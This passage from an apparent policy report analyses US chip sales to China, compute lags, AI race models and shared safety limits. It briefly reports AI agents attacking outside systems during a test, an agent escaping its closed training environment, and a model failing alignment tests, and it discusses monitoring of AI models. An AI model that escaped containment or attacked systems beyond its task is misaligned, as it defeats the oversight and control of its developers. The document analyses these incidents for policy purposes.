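IFP calculates that the United States would lose 1.7 times as much compute as China gained. The ratio is nearly 2 for some AMD and Amazon chips that compete for the same factories, and about 2.6 for one Microsoft chip. These are upper limits that would apply only if supply couldn't grow at all.

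Whether any of this happens depends on when Nvidia made the chips. It had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and selling those uses no factory capacity. American customers had also mostly stopped buying that generation. Sales of H100s and H200s outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But the price of renting an H200 rose by about 25% during 2025, so some American companies might have bought the stock at the $27,000 per chip that Nvidia was reportedly quoting Chinese buyers.

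The evidence of displacement is stronger for the roughly 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made between January and early March 2026. Makers of processors, memory and packaging were short of capacity, and when Nvidia paused H200 production in March, it reportedly used the capacity for its newest chips. The American rule forbids sales that divert production in this way. IFP, which opposes large sales, wrote its analysis to help officials apply that condition.

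The effect on the lag is still small. If all 890,000 chips under the cap were new, American buyers would lose about 1.5 million H100e, or 6.6% of Nvidia's expected 2026 production. By the lag formula, that would slow the leader by about nine days, compared with the 1.6 months that China gains. America would lose more compute than China gets, but it has so much more that the loss slows it only slightly. That slowdown would narrow the lag without making Chinese models any better. Losing 1.5 million H100e would be serious, however, for American companies that can't get enough chips to serve their customers.

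### Do sales slow China's own chipmakers?

The months China gained from imports would be temporary if buying Nvidia chips held back Huawei. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues for sales on these grounds. *Escape Velocity*, an essay by the analyst firm Futurum, summarizes his argument that denying China American chips works only for a limited time and speeds up the industry it was meant to hold back. On this view, selling chips today would shorten the American lead by a month or two but leave the United States with a weaker Chinese rival later.

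Chip sales leave China with less compute in the long run only if Chinese chipmakers lose more output than the imports provide. For the full cap, they would have to lose 890,000 H100e, which is about everything Huawei will make in 2026. That seems very unlikely at present, but it would be more likely later if Huawei's output grew. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs a year, or about 3.8 million H100e, if it had all the memory it wanted. At that rate, a three-month delay would cancel the gain.

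The best evidence that bans help domestic chipmakers is their market share. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, or 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia had 55%, and says it had 95% before the controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the spread of Chinese chips "seemingly accelerated" as the controls tightened, with developers adapting more of their models to those chips.

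Chinese makers' share would have risen even if they had sold the same number of chips, because Nvidia was selling fewer, so the rise doesn't prove that the industry grew faster than it would have otherwise. IDC also counts weak and strong chips alike. And much of the growth in 2025 came from processors and memory that Huawei had bought abroad, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

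The counterargument is that Chinese chipmakers weren't limited by demand. They sell everything they can make, and SMIC is running near full capacity. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else. That leaves memory as the bottleneck, and more orders from DeepSeek wouldn't help CXMT learn to make high-bandwidth memory any sooner. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow the drive for self-sufficiency.

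IFP argues that Beijing will protect the market for domestic chips whatever Washington does, by making some buyers use them and keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure. Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports this. Brookings notes that China attached conditions to the imports it approved to keep up its push for self-reliance. If Beijing can guarantee Huawei's sales, American exports can't reduce them much. By the same reasoning, an American ban can't increase them much either. IFP's argument therefore undercuts both the claim that American chip sales would slow Huawei and the claim that the controls have sped it up.

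Chip sales probably do slow improvements to Huawei's software, because they take skilled engineers away from fixing its tools. IFP concedes this but thinks it is too late for it to matter, since the Chinese government has already pushed DeepSeek into working with Huawei. It adds that better software is of little use without more chips to run it on.

The balance could change around 2028, when CXMT is expected to be making twenty times as much HBM as at the end of 2025. Once Huawei can make more chips than its captive customers need, each Nvidia sale could mean one fewer order for Huawei. How much that matters depends on when the most important advances in AI arrive. Brookings sets out a case for loosening the controls if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, isn't imminent. The AI Futures Project wants stricter enforcement because it expects the decisive period to be 2027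 and 2028, but it agrees that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s.

Controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more than chip sales for that later period. The AI Futures Project expects China to make advanced chips in large numbers in the early 2030s if enforcement stays weak, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforces the controls strictly and extends them to key machines and parts. IFP recommends stopping all exports to China of the lithography machines that SMIC uses for its best chips. Either measure would slow Huawei whether or not Nvidia was selling to Huawei's customers.

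## What does a longer or shorter lag do to safety?

If Chinese labs fall further behind, American labs have more time to test a model before a rival matches it. But the chip controls that lengthen the lag may also make China more suspicious and less willing to agree on limits on AI. Which effect is larger depends on how competitors behave when caution slows them down. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of races between AI developers.

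### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

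A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The laggard can win only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than the size of the lead. If it barely does so, it can expect a payoff of the leader's safety minus the lead. If it lets the leader win, it can expect the leader's safety multiplied by (1 − enmity). The two payoffs are equal when:

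leader's safety − lead = (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that would not tempt the laggard to cut corners and overtake. If its lead is larger than the enmity, it chooses complete safety.

With an illustrative lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win, and it does just as well by letting the leader win, since (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 is also 0.2. Doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity to 0.3 would make the leader completely safe.

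The effect of chip controls on safety is hard to judge because they could increase both the lead and enmity. If refusing China the full American allowance of H200s lengthened the lag from 7 months to 8.6, the lead would be 23% longer. But if enmity also rose by 23%, the leader would be no safer. The enmity that matters here is how much China would mind an American victory, because the laggard decides whether to cut corners.

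In other models, a longer lead does not always improve safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that in an earlier model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a laggard that becomes desperate when both sides are sure that superintelligence is possible and neither fears a catastrophe enough.

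An experiment with people points the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, under three levels of maximum risk. Their unsafe choices varied with the state of the race rather than with the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. Individuals' choices are weak evidence about companies and governments, but the result suggests that holding Chinese labs back could make them less careful. However, labs that are further behind also have less powerful models, so their carelessness could do less harm.

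All these models are highly simplified. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality Chinese and American labs both train and release powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues also worked out a version in which the loser's precautions matter. In that version, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

### What rivals know about each other

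Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more. The table applies their formulas to two teams. The first column gives the range of possible capabilities, and a wider range means skill matters more and skipping precautions matters less.

| Capability lies between | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
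|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 and 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a team takes big risks only if it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only when both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also take big risks if their capabilities are close. The exception is the bottom row, where enmity is low, skill differs little, and public knowledge is safer than private.

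Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In the older model the highest score always wins, but in theirs a state that is behind still has a chance:

chance of winning = e^(m × own score) ÷ (e^(m × own score) + e^(m × rival's score))

m measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because giving up a little safety then greatly raises a state's chance of winning. Public information is riskier than private information only when m is high, above about 6 in one worked example. At lower values, states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close gain little by cutting corners.

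The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented some of that race. But information sped up the satellite race, because the launch of Sputnik showed the American government that the two countries were close and led it to hurry its own programme.

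China's compute may be a similar case. Published estimates for the end of 2025 run from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, so an American government that believed the top figure could race against a rival with less than half the compute it feared. American labs are also hard to assess from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid speeding up other developers.

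Whether more openness would help depends on how decisive the AI race is. So far, Chinese labs have usually matched American models within 4 to 8 months, so a small lead hasn't been decisive. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, a small lead could become decisive, and publishing exact measurements of a close race might be dangerous.

### Do labs spend a lead on safety?

In a ChinaTalk interview in February 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the best-known version of the argument that a lead allows time for safety work. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind. He called export controls a way to get a larger "buffer" without racing faster, but added that the plan might not work.

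Amodei made a different case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published shortly before the interview. He argued that controls could keep China from getting millions of chips and so leave powerful AI in the hands of the United States and its allies, at least for a while. He suggested that this temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems could help build better ones. This argument is about who wins, and a country that acted on it might spend its whole lead on getting further ahead.

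Suppose that labs did spend a quarter of any lead on safety, as in Amodei's example. The time that chip policy could buy would be:

| Change in Chinese labs' compute | Effect on the lag (estimated) | Extra time for safety (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't receive the full H200 allowance | 1.6 months longer | 12 days |
| China loses all its rented compute | 2 months longer | 15 days |
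| China had never obtained any foreign compute | 5–10 months longer | 5–11 weeks |

Even the largest effect in the table is shorter than the delay Amodei now thinks is necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. However, a month of safety work may be worth more now than it was in 2025, since today's models can help with the research and researchers can learn much more from them about how AI goes wrong.

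The bigger problem with the argument is that a leading lab's closest rival is usually another American lab. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on the gap between the first and second teams, so pushing the third team back makes no difference. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the same month, November 2026. A longer Chinese lag doesn't give either company more time if it fears losing customers to the other.

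Amodei answers that companies in one country can all be subject to the same law, while the United States and China have no authority above them. In the 2026 essay he proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The size of their lead over China would then determine how long those labs could slow down together. The argument for a lead therefore depends on a domestic rule as well as chip controls. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the companies should write that rule and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

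#### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI recently stopped some of its own work without any such rule. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The main reasons the company gave were that its AI agents had attacked outside systems during a test (the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident) and that early evidence suggested its forthcoming Astra model could be dangerous as a hacking tool.

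In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

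The two pauses lasted about 26 days in total, roughly an eighth of the 7 months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. The existing lead over China was therefore long enough to cover them, and the much smaller gap between American labs didn't prevent them. Incidents caused both pauses, though, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it stopped because it felt comfortably ahead. The pauses show that a lab under competitive pressure will stop briefly after an incident, but they are poor evidence that a lab with a longer lead would stop for longer, or would stop before anything went wrong.

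OpenAI's new precautions also use compute. It estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% on top of the computing it monitors. If that applied to everything a lab did, which it doesn't, then with effective compute growing 15-fold a year the cost would be:

12 × ln(1.2) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.8 months

So a lab could monitor all its AI systems this closely and fall behind by less than a month.

Opponents of a slowdown, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, worry that China would use the time to catch up. A Chinese lab 7 months behind would catch up if American labs stood still for long enough, but it would probably take more than 7 months. Chinese labs make part of their progress by copying American methods and training on American models' answers, and they would have less to copy if American labs released nothing new.

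### Mistrust, monitoring and leverage

In his 2026 essay, Amodei also asked the US government not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead.

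These reactions support the claim that denying chips adds to mistrust, but they come from a ministry and a state newspaper with their own reasons to object. China's drive for self-reliance in chips also began before the controls. Selling chips has not produced much trust so far either, since Beijing was wary of both the H20 and the H200.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a broader objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a country would race to superintelligence only if it believed the winner would gain overwhelming power. But if that is true, rivals have every reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it gets there, and a government in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds. They conclude that the reasons for racing are also reasons for cooperating. The argument is strongest against the plan in Amodei's 2025 essay, which depends on that kind of lasting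 advantage. It is weaker against using chip controls to gain time for a slowdown, provided China believes this is their purpose.

#### Which chips can outsiders monitor?

Any agreement to slow down would need a way to check that both sides kept it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that face a high risk of disaster and would each stop if and only if the others did. When they can't see each other clearly, each keeps going in the hope that the others will quit first. A separate Chinese chip industry could make that problem worse, because foreign companies would have no records of its chips and no control over how they work.

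Chip hardware can't yet do much of the checking. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or limiting AI chips and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. For instance, nobody has a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take 4 more years for enough chips to contain them. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari wrote, enough chips would have them between late 2031 and early 2034. The AI Futures Project expects China to make advanced chips in large numbers in the early 2030s if the controls stay weak, so the meters might become common only around the time China stops needing foreign chips.

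Simpler monitoring methods are available now. Cloud companies already record who uses which chips and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, at least when the customer isn't trying to hide it. Inspectors can also look for large data centres by their electricity use and heat, whatever chips are inside. Epoch AI used satellite images to study Huawei's site at Horinger. A separate chip industry would therefore be harder, but not impossible, to monitor.

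How a Chinese lab gets its compute matters a great deal for safety. The owner of a rented chip can see how much a customer uses and can cut off access at once. Nvidia knows who bought a licensed H200 but can't take it back. A smuggled chip leaves few honest records, and a domestic one is entirely under Chinese control. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei was less immediately worried about rented chips, though he wanted large-scale renting to end. The American rental rule of November 2026 restricts the easiest kind of access to monitor, although the US government could still use licences to set conditions on it.

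#### Chips as a bargaining tool

Some researchers want to use access to chips as a reward for accepting safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. The chip supply chain suits this because many of its steps involve only one to three companies, whereas each controlled good in the nuclear industry has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

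China still depends heavily on foreign compute, which gives the United States bargaining power, but the United States has not used it to ask for safety measures. Its conditions for H200 sales mainly concern payment, American supply and who uses the chips. Beijing has been reluctant to accept even these chips, which suggests that it would give up little to get more of them. It would probably care more about the rented compute its labs already rely on, or about chips much better than the H200.

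The gap between the two countries also affects what they can agree on. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied pacts in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither very small nor very large. Moderate dependence on imported chips might keep China in that middle range, but no one has worked out what the range would be in months of AI progress. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a pause by both sides becomes more stable as the winner's advantage shrinks. Sharing the benefits of AI would help shrink that advantage whether or not China imported chips.

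American leverage over China will shrink as Chinese chipmakers improve, and the United States also loses some each time it cuts off chips. Supporters of chip sales and of export controls could both accept this and still disagree about policy. The United States can still threaten to withhold a great deal if the important AI advances come by 2028, but China would have much less reason to bargain if they come in the mid-2030s, after it has had to build its own chip industry.

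### How long defenders have

A longer lag gives defenders more time to prepare for dangerous abilities, and this benefit doesn't depend on how the leading labs behave. Chinese labs publish the weights of most of their best models, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. When a dangerous ability first appears, defenders therefore have roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind the frontier before that ability is available to everyone.

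In cybersecurity, measured lags in 2026 were 4 to 7 months. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached its critical level of hacking ability, so a rough estimate for an open-weight model with the same ability is:

7 August 2026 + 4 to 7 months = early December 2026 to early March 2027

This is probably too early, because researchers usually measure lags from a model's public release rather than from a company's first internal finding. Kimi K3 also did much worse on the hardest hacking tests than on average ones. But the estimate shows how little time organisations have to find flaws in old software, write repairs and install them.

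A change of weeks or months in the lag matters a lot for safety. Denying China the full H200 allowance would add about 1.6 months to a lag of 4 to 7 months, making it 23% to 40% longer. The rental rule could have a larger effect, because Moonshot makes the strongest open-weight models and appears to depend heavily on rented chips. A lab that lost three quarters of its compute would fall back about 6 months, which would roughly double the time defenders have now if no other open-weight developer filled the gap.

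That last condition matters because American developers such as Reflection also publish their models' weights, so beyond some point delaying Chinese labs wouldn't delay the spread of an ability. Chinese labs could also stop publishing their best models, which would give defenders more time even if those labs had all the chips they wanted. Amodei predicted in the ChinaTalk interview that companies that start with open weights often stop when they need to make money.

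The extra time helps only defenders who can use a strong model before attackers get one. Programmes such as Anthropic's, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos models, make use of that time. But Chinese hospitals and banks mostly can't buy Claude or OpenAI's models, so a longer Chinese lag makes them wait longer for defensive tools, while foreign attackers may already have better ones.

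### What imported chips would change for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common yardstick. According to Constantin, the proposal doesn't give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set consequences for breaking the rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post containing the proposal, acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

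Pachocki proposed the yardstick, and he had published OpenAI's loss figures (loss is the logarithm of perplexity) the previous week. Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

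If only American labs signed the agreement, a Chinese lab 7 months behind would reach the first limit about 7 months after they did and could go past it. The American labs would have that long to develop safeguards before they had to choose between keeping the limit and keeping their lead. Imported chips would shorten that period, by up to 1.6 months for the full H200 allowance. This is the most direct reason for signatories to want chip controls, and also a reason to bring Chinese labs into the agreement, since a limit that covered them could still hold after they caught up.

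Kaplan's objections are especially relevant to China. Between 2025 and mid-2026, about half of the progress of open-weight models did not come from better text prediction. A Chinese lab could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which suits imported chips with fast memory, such as the H20 and H200. If only perplexity were limited, a Chinese lab with many chips could end up with the more capable model.

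A limit on compute would connect more directly to chip policy. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest restricting how much compute companies spend on making models more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety research. They would rather count some harmless work toward the limit by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. Anthropic has begun to publish the kind of information this would require. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its compute.

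To apply such a limit to China, inspectors would need to know how many chips each lab had. Nvidia and the cloud companies could provide those numbers for chips they had sold or rented out. For smuggled chips, even the national total is uncertain by a factor of more than five, and no outsider knows which labs have them. A Chinese lab that bought its chips openly would therefore be much easier to include in an agreement than one that had to smuggle them.
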